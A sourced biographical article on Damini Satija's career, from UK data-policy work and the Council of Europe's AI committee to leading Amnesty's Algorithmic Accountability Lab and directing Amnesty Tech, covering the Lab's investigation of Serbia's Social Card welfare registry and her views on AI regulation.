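# Damini Satija's career, from British data policy to Amnesty Tech

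## Education and policy work for the British government

Damini Satija, a specialist in technology and human rights, directs Amnesty Tech, Amnesty International's programme of about 30 people in that field. The latest dated source for her post is *Careers in Tech and Human Rights with Damini Satija* (2026), a notice for a talk on 8 April 2026 at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA). It lists her as director and as an alumna of the school. Some undated biographies, including *Damini Satija* on the American Civil Liberties Union's website, list her as interim director. Before she joined Amnesty, she worked on data and AI policy for a British government body, and she represented the United Kingdom on a European committee that did preparatory work for a treaty on AI.

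Amnesty International, which describes itself as a movement of 10 million people, investigates human rights abuses and campaigns against them. Its technology programme's subjects include spyware, surveillance, the power of large technology companies and children's rights online. Satija joined Amnesty to set up the Algorithmic Accountability Lab, a team that investigates welfare automation. This is the use of software to help decide who gets benefits, housing or other public support, or whom to investigate for fraud. For example, a city with far more applicants than flats might use software to rank them by a score computed from their records. An error in a family's file could move it down the list without the family ever learning why.

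### Degrees and early jobs

Satija has a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of California, Berkeley, and a Master of Public Administration from Columbia, where she specialised in technology policy. The notes to Gutu's podcast episode *Algorithmic Accountability... and What That Means from a Human Rights Perspective* list both degrees. The master's is a professional degree, meant mostly for people going into government or other public bodies, and her next known job was in that sector.

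Little is documented about the years between Columbia and that job. The ACLU biography and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Damini Satija* both mention "a number of tech policy roles" before Amnesty. No source found for either degree gives a graduation date or names a role earlier than her British one. The two biographies match almost word for word, including the same misspelling of her British employer's name, so they probably come from one text and count as one piece of evidence.

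### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Satija was a senior policy adviser at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the British government's expert body on data and AI policy. The earliest dated document showing her in the post is from July 2021, though she may well have started earlier.

Because staff of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), including Satija, represented Britain in talks between governments, it seems fairer to think of the CDEI as a part of the government that made policy with outside advice than as a watchdog over the state. MIT Sloan Management Review describes it as the government's "independent expert body", and its advisory board did include members from outside government. Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair in 2022, was a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who had earlier worked at Amazon, according to the CDEI's list of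 members.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was best known for two long policy reviews, which its *Two year review* puts first among its achievements. One covered online targeting, the use of data about people to choose which posts, products or advertisements each of them sees. The other covered bias in algorithmic decision-making, where a system that helps make decisions about people treats some groups worse than others without good reason. The CDEI also worked on how public bodies could share data in a way people would trust, and on the use of data in the pandemic response. Over time it went beyond reviews and did more to help other organisations adopt responsible practices.

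Satija does not appear in any source as a contributor to the bias review, though bias in government systems later became one of her main subjects. The online targeting review came out in February 2020, seventeen months before the earliest dated record of her at the CDEI.

Her duties are also hard to establish. In British government, a policy adviser is normally a member of staff who researches a question, weighs the options and drafts advice for more senior officials or ministers. Political appointees are a separate group, called special advisers. A biography from the podcast Me, Myself, and AI (2023) fits that description of a policy adviser, saying that she advised the government on data and AI ethics. Official documents connect her by name to only one piece of CDEI work, which she did at the Council of Europe.

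The CDEI's advisory board held its last meeting on 5 September 2023 and closed four days later, by which time Satija was at Amnesty. The closure applied only to the board, not the staff. According to the minutes of that meeting (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023), Felicity Burch of the CDEI told the departing members that her team wanted to keep them involved in its work. It is less clear what happened to the team after that autumn.

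### Britain's seat at the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of European states. It is separate from the European Union, and Britain remained a member after leaving the EU. In 2021 it had 47 member states.

Satija's biographies describe her as the UK's policy expert on the Council's committee on "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights". The Council had two successive committees on AI, and neither had that name. The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) worked under terms of reference from September 2019 and finished in December 2021. Its task was to determine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it should contain. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) began work in 2022 and wrote the treaty.

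The official lists of participants point to CAHAI. Andrew Harding and Cailean Osborne, also from the CDEI, represented Britain at the January 2021 meeting of CAHAI's Policy Development Group, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) on that meeting. Satija had joined the delegation by the full committee's online meeting of 5 to 7 July, where the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) lists her among eight British participants. The Council of Europe's *Nominations Received for the Working Group* (2021), dated 7 October, lists her as the UK's member of the Policy Development Group and Christopher Thomas, a policy adviser on AI assurance (ways of checking that an AI system does what its makers claim), as her substitute. She attended the group's last meeting on 11 and 12 October, according to the attendance list in the Council of Europe's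 *Abridged Report* (2021) of that month.

Satija no longer appears on the attendance lists after October. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2021) for CAHAI's closing session, held from 30 November to 2 December, names five British representatives, including Thomas but not Satija. Its *List of Participants* (2022) for the CAI's opening session in Rome the following April names three, and she is not among them. Her absence would be consistent with leaving the CDEI in late 2021, but she may have missed the meetings for other reasons.

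Britain had several experts involved in CAHAI, though "the UK's policy expert" might also suggest that it had only one. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, sat on CAHAI's bureau, the small group that steered the committee. The July delegation included two government lawyers and an official from the Office for Artificial Intelligence. Satija held Britain's seat in one of CAHAI's three working groups, a role that is narrower than the phrase suggests and easier to document.

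The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) lists 129 representatives on the committee, including 47 from member states, 26 from internet companies and 17 from human rights, civil society and academic organisations. Working groups therefore did much of the detailed work. One handled the legal framework, another ran a public consultation, and the Policy Development Group took up questions that CAHAI's feasibility study of December 2020 had omitted or only touched on.

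According to Council of Europe minutes, the Policy Development Group chose two subjects in January 2021 and set up a smaller team for each. One team worked on impact assessment, a structured check of the harm an AI system could do to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The other wrote guidance on how public authorities should use AI. Members could join either team or both, and it isn't known which Satija chose.

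The full committee discussed both subjects at the July meeting, which Satija attended. Most delegations supported the draft model for impact assessment. Some wanted the assessment to cover the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, but most thought it should concentrate on risks, because otherwise it would be too unwieldy to use. The Council of Europe recorded unanimous support for the approach taken in the paper on the public sector. The committee concluded that any rules for public administration in the treaty should stay general, and that later agreements could deal with particular areas.

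At the October meeting, Leslie presented a 355-page proposal from the Alan Turing Institute on how to carry out the assessments. The group discussed it and took note of it, but was never meant to adopt it. Members then went through the two texts they were to hand on. Some delegations wanted each country to define what an impact assessment should contain, but the majority refused. The group also agreed that an authority or company that uses an existing system for a new purpose or in a new setting needs to assess the risks again, because a system that is harmless in one office can do damage in another. Software built to predict how many staff a benefits office will need raises different questions once someone uses it to pick out claimants for investigation.

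The text on the public sector is closest to Satija's later work at Amnesty. According to the Council of Europe report, members particularly emphasised human oversight and people's right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. They also wanted people to have a right to deal with a human being instead if the consequences for them could be serious. They widened a passage on gender equality to cover other forms of discrimination, and another on vulnerable groups to cover anyone a system harms. They discussed public registers of the AI systems that authorities use, and thought each entry should include the system's purpose, the organisations involved, the model and the impact assessment. The group approved both texts unanimously, although the Russian representative told the secretariat afterwards that his delegation could not support either.

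None of this can be attributed to Satija personally. The reports are summaries that mostly refer to "some delegations" or "the majority" and seldom attach a position to a country, so they don't show what Britain argued for or what she thought of it. Even a full transcript would be weak evidence of her own views, because a state's representative in such a group speaks to a government brief. The documents do show that by October 2021 she had attended detailed talks on how governments should account for the AI they use.

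The day after the committee finished, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which took part in CAHAI on behalf of the Council's conference of international NGOs, published a response by civil society groups. ECNL's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) said the recommendations "fall far short of what is needed" on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This criticism applied to the whole committee's output, and Satija did not attend the final session, where delegations settled the text.

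CAHAI's proposals went to the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body. The CAI then negotiated a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024 and scheduled it to open for signature on 5 September 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. That account predates the opening, so it does not cover which states have ratified the treaty or whether it is in force.

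## Setting up and leading the Algorithmic Accountability Lab

Satija probably joined Amnesty in late 2021 or 2022, though the sources found don't give the date. She was still representing Britain at the Council of Europe in mid-October 2021. According to her ACLU biography, she joined Amnesty to set up the Lab, so the Lab can't be much older than her time there. An Amnesty advertisement for a leadership post at Amnesty Tech, archived in May 2022, lists algorithmic discrimination in the public sector among the programme's priorities. The Lab could have been already running or still being planned at that point.

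Amnesty had worked on AI for some years by then. Anna Bacciarelli "initiated" its global programme on AI and algorithmic accountability, according to *Anna Bacciarelli*, a profile published by Human Rights Watch, where she later worked. She led research on algorithms, automation and biometrics (the use of physical features such as faces to identify people), and her work contributed to Amnesty's call for a ban on facial recognition surveillance. PILA's *Amnesty International* (2020), a vacancy notice, shows that Amnesty was seeking another AI researcher that April. A few months later, Sara Baker's *The Journey of Amnesty Tech*, a case study for the non-profit The Engine Room, counted 15 people in Amnesty Tech and listed AI and big data as one of its three teams.

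Amnesty had also worked on welfare algorithms before Satija founded the lab. In 2021, which she spent mostly at the CDEI, it published an investigation of a system that Dutch authorities used to look for childcare benefit fraud. The authorities had wrongly accused many families and made them pay money back, which drove some into debt and out of their homes. Satija's team was new in focusing mainly on the automation of public services.

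Satija and her colleague Matt Mahmoudi recorded two episodes of MIT Sloan Management Review's podcast *Me, Myself, and AI* in 2023. In the first, *Protecting Society From AI Harms*, she called the Lab "relatively new" and said it had seven members, including data scientists, human rights researchers, and specialists in advocacy and law. They studied welfare automation, in which she included education and health care, and were particularly interested in whether it does more harm to already marginalised groups.

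The lab's mix of professions follows a practice that Amnesty Tech had before Satija joined. Baker found that for every technologist it hired, the programme looked for someone with a more traditional human rights background, partly because technologists had struggled with Amnesty's bureaucracy. The mix is also useful because a data scientist can test a welfare system only if the government hands over data or code, and governments often refuse. When they refuse, the work falls to people who can interview claimants and read tender documents.

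### Serbia's Social Card registry

This happened in Serbia, the subject of the best-documented investigation from Satija's time as head. A law in force since March 2022 created the Social Card registry, a central database for checking who qualifies for social assistance. The assistance was already meagre. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) gives the income limit for a single person as 11,445 dinars (97 euros) a month, below the country's absolute poverty line of 12,500 dinars.

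The registry draws on records from the interior ministry, the tax administration, the pension fund, the employment service and the housing register. It also includes data on claimants' relatives, and the law allows it to include some former partners. *Serbia and Social Services*, a summary of an earlier Amnesty legal opinion, puts the number of data categories at 130. The software regularly compares this data with the eligibility rules. If something doesn't match, it notifies a social worker and grades the case red, yellow or green by urgency. A red notification can mean that someone may no longer qualify, or that they may be entitled to more.

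Officially, the registry determines only which cases a social worker reviews and how soon, and the social worker decides whether the payments stop. But the registry counts as the authoritative source, so a claimant who disputes a record has to get it corrected at the office that supplied it. Claimants have 15 days to appeal. Those who miss the deadline must wait three months to reapply.

The labour ministry declined to release full documentation or the source code, citing intellectual property and the security of personal data, so Amnesty's researchers pieced together how the registry worked from the law, tender documents, the loan agreement that helped fund it, training materials, and letters and a meeting with the ministry. They made three research visits between November 2022 and September 2023. They interviewed 21 recipients of assistance, 15 of them Roma, along with four social workers,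 eight officials and eight people from civil society groups, and read the files of five people who had appealed. Amnesty had also backed a challenge to the law at Serbia's Constitutional Court and, in *Serbia's Social Card Law* (2023), had raised the law with a Council of Europe anti-racism body.

Interviews like these are good evidence of how payments are stopped, but they can't show how often this happens wrongly, because Amnesty mostly interviewed people who had lost support.

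Some of the records were false. Jelena, a single mother, had earned 6,000 dinars for four days' work, but the tax data listed 150,000. She brought proof from another state office and still lost her assistance. Other records were accurate but misinterpreted. When Mirjana's daughter died in February 2023, a human rights organisation paid 20,000 dinars into Mirjana's account towards the funeral. The registry counted the donation as income, and her assistance stopped. She won her second appeal that November.

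Outdated records also caused Dinko's household of nine to lose its assistance, because they still listed two cars that his father had sold for scrap years before. Scrap dealers in Serbia often leave a car in the seller's name to avoid tax. One social worker told the researchers that staff used to know this and didn't count several cars registered to a very poor Roma family as wealth.

In Kraljevo, by contrast, the data may well have been right. More than a hundred families in one informal settlement lost assistance in the first months after the registry detected what they had earned from selling scrap and other recyclable waste. The income rules dated from 2011, but social workers had been able to overlook small sums. Amnesty International argued that the registry removed this discretion, so a harsh rule now applied without exception. It also found that a month of extra income could trigger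 a review at once, while people who then lost that income had to go through the slower process of reapplying.

Social workers could in theory have caught many of these mistakes. But recipients said they were repeatedly told that "the new system from Belgrade" had decided. Some social workers told Amnesty that they had no technical way to override a notification, and others feared punishment if they did, since the ministry could now watch what they entered. Amnesty attributed part of this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement. Training social workers to be more sceptical of computers wouldn't remove their fear of punishment, however.

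The total number of people affected is much less certain. Serbia had 176,000 recipients in August 2023, 35,000 fewer than when the law took effect in March 2022, although poverty had hardly changed. Amnesty acknowledged that it could not tell how many of those 35,000 the registry had removed. The number of recipients had also fallen slightly faster before the law, from 268,000 in 2018 to about 210,000 in 2020. It then seems to have stayed level until the law took effect, if the two sets of figures count people in the same way. The renewed fall is consistent with Amnesty's account but doesn't prove it.

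Amnesty also reported that the registry had some advantages. Many claimants no longer had to collect paper documents from several offices. The ministry counted 106,838 cases in the first year where it told people they could claim something more, but it gave no figure for those it had flagged as ineligible.

The ministry rejected the findings. It denied that the registry involved any automation, a claim that is hard to accept, since software collects the data and picks out the cases. It also said that social workers had full autonomy and that the income data was "100% accurate", and it blamed Mirjana's case on a social worker's error. In *The Social Card Registry in Serbia*, a later talk on Amnesty's research, Jelena Sesar did, however, call the system "fairly rudimentary" and stress that it did not involve algorithmic decision-making.

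The World Bank had made the Social Card law a condition of an 82.6 million euro loan to Serbia. Amnesty contacted the Bank five times but had received no response by publication. The Bank responded later, after people in Serbia complained to its Inspection Panel, which examines whether the Bank has followed its own policies. In September 2024 the Bank's management replied that the alleged harm had nothing to do with the law or the registry, according to the Panel's *Public Sector Efficiency and Green Recovery*. The Panel visited Serbia and recommended investigating two of the complaints, about wrongful exclusions and about slow and inaccessible appeals. Management then organised workshops, supported training for officials and paid for further analysis, and the Panel withdrew its recommendation. The Bank's board closed the matter on 18 December 2025, so the Panel never investigated whether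 the Bank had checked properly for these risks.

The registry is still in use. A 11 Initiative, the Serbian legal aid group behind the court challenge, reported 150,226 recipients in March 2026 in *Social Card continues to push poor people out of the social protection* (2026). It also counted more than 60,000 people who had lost assistance in four years, and only 1,818 appeals. The 60,000 figure needs some care because, for the latest year, A 11's count of people who "lost their right" is exactly the difference between two annual totals. That net change also depends on how many people joined and how many left because they were better off. The Constitutional Court had not yet ruled on the challenge A 11 filed in April 2022.

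Satija appears in the sources as head of the Lab and public spokesperson. In Amnesty International's press release for the report, she said that the registry had locked thousands of people out of the social safety net. She called on governments and the World Bank to assess human rights risks both when they design such systems and when they introduce them, and said that a system whose risks they cannot prevent "should not be rolled out". RFE/RL's *Amnesty International Faults Serbia, World Bank For 'Stripping' Vulnerable Of Social Assistance* carried her remarks. No source found shows that she conducted the interviews or wrote the report. As head of the Lab she may have shaped the work considerably, but that is a guess. Sesar said in her talk that Amnesty wanted Serbia to pause the registry until it had assessed the risks and put safeguards in place, while A 11 wants the law repealed.

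### The case against relying on technical fixes

In Serbia, simple software did a lot of damage because of the rules and offices around it. Satija had made a similar, more general argument in the podcast. One of the hosts, Sam Ransbotham of Boston College, remarked that neither guest talked about AI as if it did things by itself. Satija agreed that the Lab was "very focused on the actor". It wanted to know who had designed a tool and how, who was using it and in what setting. She said that investigators who ask only what is wrong with the AI can wrongly assume that there is a technical fix.

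She gave the example of immigration, where a tool that officials use will help carry out hostile policies if the prevailing attitude to immigrants is hostile, however well the tool works. She also preferred to speak of bad use rather than bad actors, because people can cause harm with a tool they adopted for decent reasons.

Her main example was a tool for allocating public housing in San Francisco. Its developers meant it to help social workers have better-informed conversations with people who needed housing. It assessed how vulnerable a person was, and the social worker could use that assessment in judging how much help to offer. Satija said that in practice, social workers made yes-or-no decisions based on the output.

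The difference matters most for someone whose record is incomplete. Suppose a woman has been sleeping on friends' sofas and has never told any agency, so the tool rates her need as low. In a conversation, the social worker may ask where she slept last week and discover the gap, but nobody asks if the rating alone decides her case. A more accurate model would help some applicants, but they still wouldn't have that conversation.

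Satija was recalling a news story from about a year earlier. She didn't name the tool or say how many people it had affected, so the example is more an illustration of her argument than proof of it. She also wavered a little between calling it bad use and unintended use. It could also be partly bad design, since busy people who are given a single rating can easily treat it as a verdict.

The other host, Shervin Khodabandeh of the consulting firm BCG, asked why at least part of the remedy shouldn't be technical. Satija accepted that methods for reducing bias exist and that design is "really important as well", but said that the Lab did not want to confine itself to them. People can still use a corrected tool in discriminatory ways. Such tools also need large amounts of personal data, which raises the problem of surveillance. And if a family loses its benefits because of an algorithm, it may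 be unable to pay the rent or buy food, and withdrawing the algorithm afterwards doesn't undo that harm.

Mahmoudi went further than Satija in the episode, arguing that what is written in the code is "somewhat irrelevant" and that what matters is what the system does in the world. He cited the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on child protection, where social workers see a red signal if a family has attracted too many reports. He thought that replacing the signal with a description would not fix the system around it.

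Khodabandeh tried again, suggesting more specifically that developers could add safeguards, prompts or further data to make it almost impossible for a social worker simply to defer to the tool. Satija replied that the first safeguard comes earlier, in asking whether a task needs automating at all. She was concerned that policymakers, technology companies and funders define the problems AI is supposed to solve, while the Black and Brown communities that often bear the harm have little say. This is a reasonable point about which systems to build, but it leaves open whether Khodabandeh's safeguards would work in existing ones.

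The Serbian findings, which came out later, suggest that both had a point. Better data would have spared Jelena, and a way to mark a payment as a donation might have spared Mirjana. Amnesty International itself recommended higher data quality standards. But no change to the software would have helped the scrap collectors of Kraljevo much, because the system had applied the income limit as written. Amnesty therefore also asked the government to raise the limit and to consider letting very poor people keep small earnings.

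Ransbotham objected that part of him still liked the idea of giving social workers a tool that was imperfect but better than what they had. His mother had been a social worker, and he described the field as understaffed and overworked. Mahmoudi answered, and Satija did not add to his reply. Drawing on Eubanks again, Mahmoudi argued that a state can end up spending more on propping up a failed technology than it would have spent on hiring more social workers. He also complained that developers can excuse a product's failures indefinitely by calling it unfinished, and he wanted regulation now. He thought the European Union's AI Act, on which he said Satija was working extensively, was a good first attempt.

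This addresses the cost but only part of the objection. Ransbotham was asking whether families do better with the tool than without it, and neither guest offered a comparison. Amnesty's report on Serbia comes closer to an answer, arguing that governments should show that a system is more accurate and better suited to the task before they use it. Serbia's registry fails that test for lack of published evidence, even though it saved some people a good deal of paperwork.

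### The change of head

Satija still led the Lab at the end of 2023, according to the December release on Serbia. Amnesty International UK had also identified her as the Lab's leader in a statement on 1 November, the day Britain's AI Safety Summit opened. In it, she urged the organisers not to let speculation about "existential threats" lead the discussion. A week earlier, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had promoted AI as a way to clamp down on benefit fraud, a use much closer to the Lab's concerns.

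By the following spring, Likhita Banerji had succeeded Satija as head of the Lab. re:publica's *Likhita Banerji*, part of the programme for its Berlin conference on 27–29 May 2024, lists her in that role. Satija therefore led the team for at most a little over two and a half years, and perhaps much less.

Some of her profiles don't quite match this. The one published by Amnesty International USA still calls her head of the seven-person Lab, although its photograph seems to date from May 2024. The notes to Gutu's podcast list her as both head of the Lab and interim director of Amnesty Tech. Most likely, she held both jobs for a while and some pages then went out of date. She had held two posts at once before. A 2023 biography in Chartable's listing for the second podcast episode, *Protecting Society From AI Harms*, describes her as head of the Lab and a deputy director of Amnesty Tech.

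## Directing Amnesty Tech and speaking in public

Satija was a deputy director of Amnesty Tech by 13 September 2023, the date MIT Sloan Management Review set for the second podcast episode. She was director by 10 February 2025, when Amnesty International (2025) called her "Director of the technology and human rights programme" in a statement.

In between, she was interim director. The notes to Gutu's podcast, Technically Biased, suggest that she took that post before giving up the Lab, so she probably started between September 2023 and late May 2024.

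Some undated profiles still call her interim director and are therefore out of date, including ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Damini Satija* and her panellist page at MIT Sloan Management Review. The sources found do not name her or a successor in the post after SIPA's talk in April 2026. She may well still hold it in December 2026, but that is an assumption.

The director's post covers much more than the Lab did, from spyware (software that secretly takes information from someone's phone or computer) to AI policy and children's rights online. Amnesty International Ireland's list of releases includes three examples from 2025. In August, Amnesty published a briefing on breaking up with Big Tech. In September, it reported that foreign companies were supplying Pakistan's surveillance and censorship, and in November it announced that more than 170,000 people had signed a petition asking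 TikTok to change its addictive design. Satija was director at the time, but the list doesn't credit anyone for this work, so her own part in it is unclear.

The Lab mostly investigates governments, while much of the wider programme's work concerns companies. Satija had argued in the podcast that the two are hard to separate because governments increasingly buy their technology instead of building it.

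### Law written around outcomes

The second podcast episode has the fullest account found of her views on regulation. The European Union was then in the last stages of negotiating its AI Act, and Amnesty was campaigning to influence it. Satija called the Act one of the most comprehensive frameworks for regulating AI, but told MIT Sloan Management Review's hosts that policymakers had tied it too closely to whichever technology was attracting attention. She said they had set out to "future-proof" the law, but didn't know how to fit in generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) when it took off.

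She wanted lawmakers to start from the outcomes they meant to prevent or promote. Many of these outcomes are already covered by human rights, such as freedom from discrimination and the right to privacy, which apply whatever the technology. Suppose a benefits office replaces a simple points score with a language model that reads claimants' files. A law about scoring software might no longer cover the office, but a law against treating disabled claimants worse without good reason still would.

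The Act as adopted addresses part of her complaint by classifying many systems according to their use. According to McKinsey's *The European Union AI Act*, the high-risk class includes systems that affect access to essential public services and benefits, as well as some used in education, employment and law enforcement. A welfare system can therefore fall into that class whether it runs on a simple formula or a more advanced model, provided it meets the Act's definition of AI. But lawmakers covered generative AI by adding separate rules for general-purpose models, which looks rather like the habit Satija was criticising.

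Still, a system whose use is on the list brings extra duties regardless of whether it harms anyone, and a harmful system that isn't listed may bring few or none.

Outcome-based law can fail too. Dutch authorities already had a legal duty not to discriminate when they wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, and that duty didn't stop them in time. Enforcing such a duty requires finding out how the system treats different groups, which usually takes records, testing and access to the software. So Satija's approach seems better suited to deciding what AI rules should achieve than to replacing detailed rules.

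Her colleagues Nolan, Maryam and Kleinman raised more specific objections in *The Urgent but Difficult Task of Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, written shortly after negotiators reached a deal on the Act in late 2023. They thought the Act went some way towards protecting people but failed the most marginalised. They opposed exemptions for law enforcement and national security, and wanted to stop companies from exporting systems that are illegal at home. They also argued that governments should be able to ban a system that is incompatible with human rights, however accurate it is.

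The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to take effect in stages. According to Andrews's *How different stakeholders are thinking about EU AI Act compliance*, organisations had six months to stop any banned uses. The rules for general-purpose models were to follow in August 2025, and the rules for high-risk systems, which matter most for welfare, in August 2026. That last date may have slipped, as OneTrust's *The EU AI Act May Be Delayed. Your AI Risk Isn’t* (2026), a notice for a webinar in June, said the timetable "may be shifting". This is weak evidence, and no source found confirms whether the high-risk rules now apply.

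### Weighing benefits against risks

In the podcast, Khodabandeh asked Satija what a good future would look like in ten years. Satija didn't have a specific one in mind, but she hoped that people who usually have no voice in technology would gain some power over it. She thought AI could help lift people out of disadvantage, but she didn't want to feel obliged to respond to every new technology by asking about its benefits and risks together.

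She gave social media as an example. For years, she said, people who pointed out its harms had felt they must also mention its benefits, and a few corporations gained enormous power as a result. She thought focusing on the harms shows where to draw red lines. The example is suggestive, but she gave no evidence that balanced discussion led to the companies' power. Weak competition law could also explain it, and so could people's tendency to join the networks their friends use.

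A good reply to her comes from human rights law itself. A state may interfere with the right to privacy for a legitimate purpose if the interference is necessary and proportionate, and nobody can judge that without asking what the interference achieves. Ignoring benefits can also hurt the people Satija wants to protect. A regulator who looked only at harms would miss the people in Serbia who learned through the Social Card registry that they could claim more.

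Ransbotham, his co-host, offered the International Atomic Energy Agency, where he had worked, as a different model. He thought it had done well at supporting good uses of nuclear technology while limiting bad ones, though he admitted to being biased. Governments weigh the benefits of nuclear technology and also keep some red lines.

So it seems right to weigh benefits for most tools, but Satija's position is strongest when one group gets the benefits and another suffers the harm. If software saves a treasury money by wrongly cutting off a few hundred families, the overall result may look good, but the savings don't help those families, and rights exist partly to stop governments from making that trade.

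MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust* reported in 2024 that 84% of its expert panel wanted companies to be required to tell customers about their use of AI. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai disagreed, arguing that such rules would quickly go out of date and would particularly burden small businesses. Sanjay Sarma of MIT was hesitant about mandatory declarations that didn't list the specific harms they were meant to address. He was more sceptical of regulation than Satija, but his condition is quite close to her demand that lawmakers begin with the outcome.

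Amnesty called for a ban on AI risk-profiling systems in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). Risk profiling means assessing whether a person or group is likely to break a law or rule. Amnesty International's release, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, called for the ban to cover migration, crime control and the detection of social security fraud, even where a human makes the final decision. The spokesman was Alexander Laufer, a researcher at Amnesty's Dutch section, and the release doesn't mention Satija.

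The call for a ban fits her argument, but Amnesty still weighed benefits against harms to some extent. It accepted that reducing fraud can be a legitimate aim, described the harms as disproportionate and argued at length that the tools don't work. It said, for example, that these systems often learn from honest mistakes on benefit forms as if they were fraud. Amnesty also said that good enough data for predicting fraud "does not and will never exist". The claim that it never will is a prediction, and is much harder to defend than the finding that governments have little evidence for the systems they use now.

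### The Paris summit

Before the British AI summit of 2023, Satija had warned about talk of existential threats. When world leaders and technology executives met in Paris for the AI Action Summit in February 2025, she was more worried about corporate influence.

Satija called for binding rules without loopholes in Amnesty International's statement *AI Action Summit must meaningfully center binding and enforceable regulation* (2025). She said the rules should apply to police, border agencies and national security bodies as well as companies, from the research stage onwards. People harmed by an AI system should be able to seek a remedy, and so would need a right to know how the system works and how officials used it in their case. She also wanted governments to deal with harm outside their own borders, including bad working conditions and environmental damage in the supply chains behind AI.

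Much of the statement was about who could attend. Satija called the place of civil society in the main programme "wholly inadequate". She said the organisers had not supported human rights advocates who needed visas to enter France, and that this particularly affected people from the "Global Majority", a term for the regions where most people live, outside the rich West.

She also argued that technology companies use a false choice between innovation and regulation to hold back rules. She was right that a country can have both, but rules do burden the organisations that have to follow them. In 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act* asked a panel of experts whether organisations would be ready for the Act's requirements as they took effect over the following year. Only 20% thought so and 47% did not, and several panellists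 expected smaller organisations to struggle.

There is no sign that the summit adopted her proposals. The following month, Amnesty's senior director of research and policy was still asking for binding rules in The Wire's *Paris summit showed policymakers ignore AI harm*. Erika Guevara Rosas spoke for Amnesty at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. In Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026), she contrasted the summit's rhetoric with the harm AI systems were doing in India.

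### Automation and austerity

Three days before the Paris statement, the website Tech Policy Press published *AI as Double Speak for Austerity*, which Satija had written with Banerji, her successor at the Lab. Banerji and Satija (2025) argued that when governments promise efficiency through AI, they are often describing cuts.

Banerji and Satija argued that governments were announcing large AI projects while cutting budgets for housing, education and health care. In their account, technology companies encouraged this because promises of efficiency appeal to governments that want to spend less, and the resulting systems treated poor people as suspects or shut them out of support. They wanted governments to immediately withdraw systems already found to cause exclusion or inequality, and to regulate the most harmful uses.

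Their main evidence came from four welfare systems. In the case of Serbia's registry, they blamed both wrong data and an inadequate social protection system. They said the Danish welfare authority's use of algorithms to look for benefit fraud had created an atmosphere of fear and mass surveillance. They also said that a Swedish system unjustly flagged marginalised groups for inspection, and that a French one gave higher risk scores to disabled people, single parents and people in poverty.

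These cases support the claim that welfare automation can do the most harm to people who are already badly off. They are weaker evidence that austerity is the reason governments automate. The article has no budget figures, and it doesn't compare governments that cut spending with those that didn't. Denmark and Sweden are among the more generous welfare states, which suggests that a government may adopt fraud detection for other reasons. Serbia fits the austerity explanation better, since the registry's law was a condition of a World Bank loan for public sector efficiency.

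Two of their other examples are less relevant. Stargate, a $500 billion project involving OpenAI and other companies to build AI infrastructure in the United States, isn't a public service. Banerji and Satija also wrote that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had disproved American companies' claims about the computing power and money that new generative AI needs. That may be a reason to doubt a sales pitch, but it has little bearing on whether a benefits system treats claimants fairly.

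It isn't possible to say which author contributed what, but Satija had already discussed the link with austerity in the 2023 podcast. She mentioned that people called these tools "austerity machines" and predicted that economic shocks would make them more common. She also used a sentence from the article about efficiency and austerity almost unchanged in her Paris statement.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit

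On 9 December 2025, Amnesty launched a guide for people who want to investigate systems like these. In Amnesty International's *Amnesty Launches New ‘Algorithmic Accountability’ Toolkit to Investigate and Expose AI-Facilitated Harms* (2025), Satija, identified as programme director, said the aim was to "democratize knowledge". She thought the need was urgent because governments were backing huge investments in AI and letting companies do as they liked, while claims about AI's benefits in public services went unchecked.

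The guide is for journalists, campaign groups, community organisations and people who think a system has affected them. It draws on Amnesty's investigations in several countries, including Britain, where Amnesty published a report on the Department for Work and Pensions in July 2025.

Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* has eight chapters, which roughly follow the course of an investigation. Someone looking into a benefits algorithm would first find out which office uses it, what is already public and whether there is a realistic way to challenge it. Later chapters deal with getting documents, interviewing the people affected and testing the software. The last two cover publicity, lobbying, lawsuits and complaints to equality bodies.

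Before starting an investigation, the guide says, researchers should check whether local groups are already doing the work, and let them lead if they have the means. Amnesty looked into Serbia's registry because the A 11 Initiative and others had asked for help. The guide also warns that an investigation can take years and still fail.

The guide recommends human rights law over AI ethics as a basis for this work, because states have already accepted obligations under it. The reasoning is almost the same as Satija's in 2023: human rights define the outcomes to seek or prevent "regardless of the technology in use", without depending on the latest hype. She may have influenced that passage, but no source found shows who wrote it.

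Amnesty's press release was more sweeping than its research. In the release, Amnesty said that the common result of these systems in any country was bias, exclusion and human rights abuses rather than efficiency. But it had acknowledged in its report on Serbia that the registry spared many claimants paperwork.

### Other appearances

Satija's conversation with Gutu on Technically Biased probably dates from late 2023 or the first half of 2024, judging by the two titles in its notes. They discussed how bias gets into algorithms, whether people can own their data, and whether companies should train ChatGPT on writers' work. The notes also say that generative AI is overhyped and environmentally unsustainable, but they don't separate her opinions from Gutu's.

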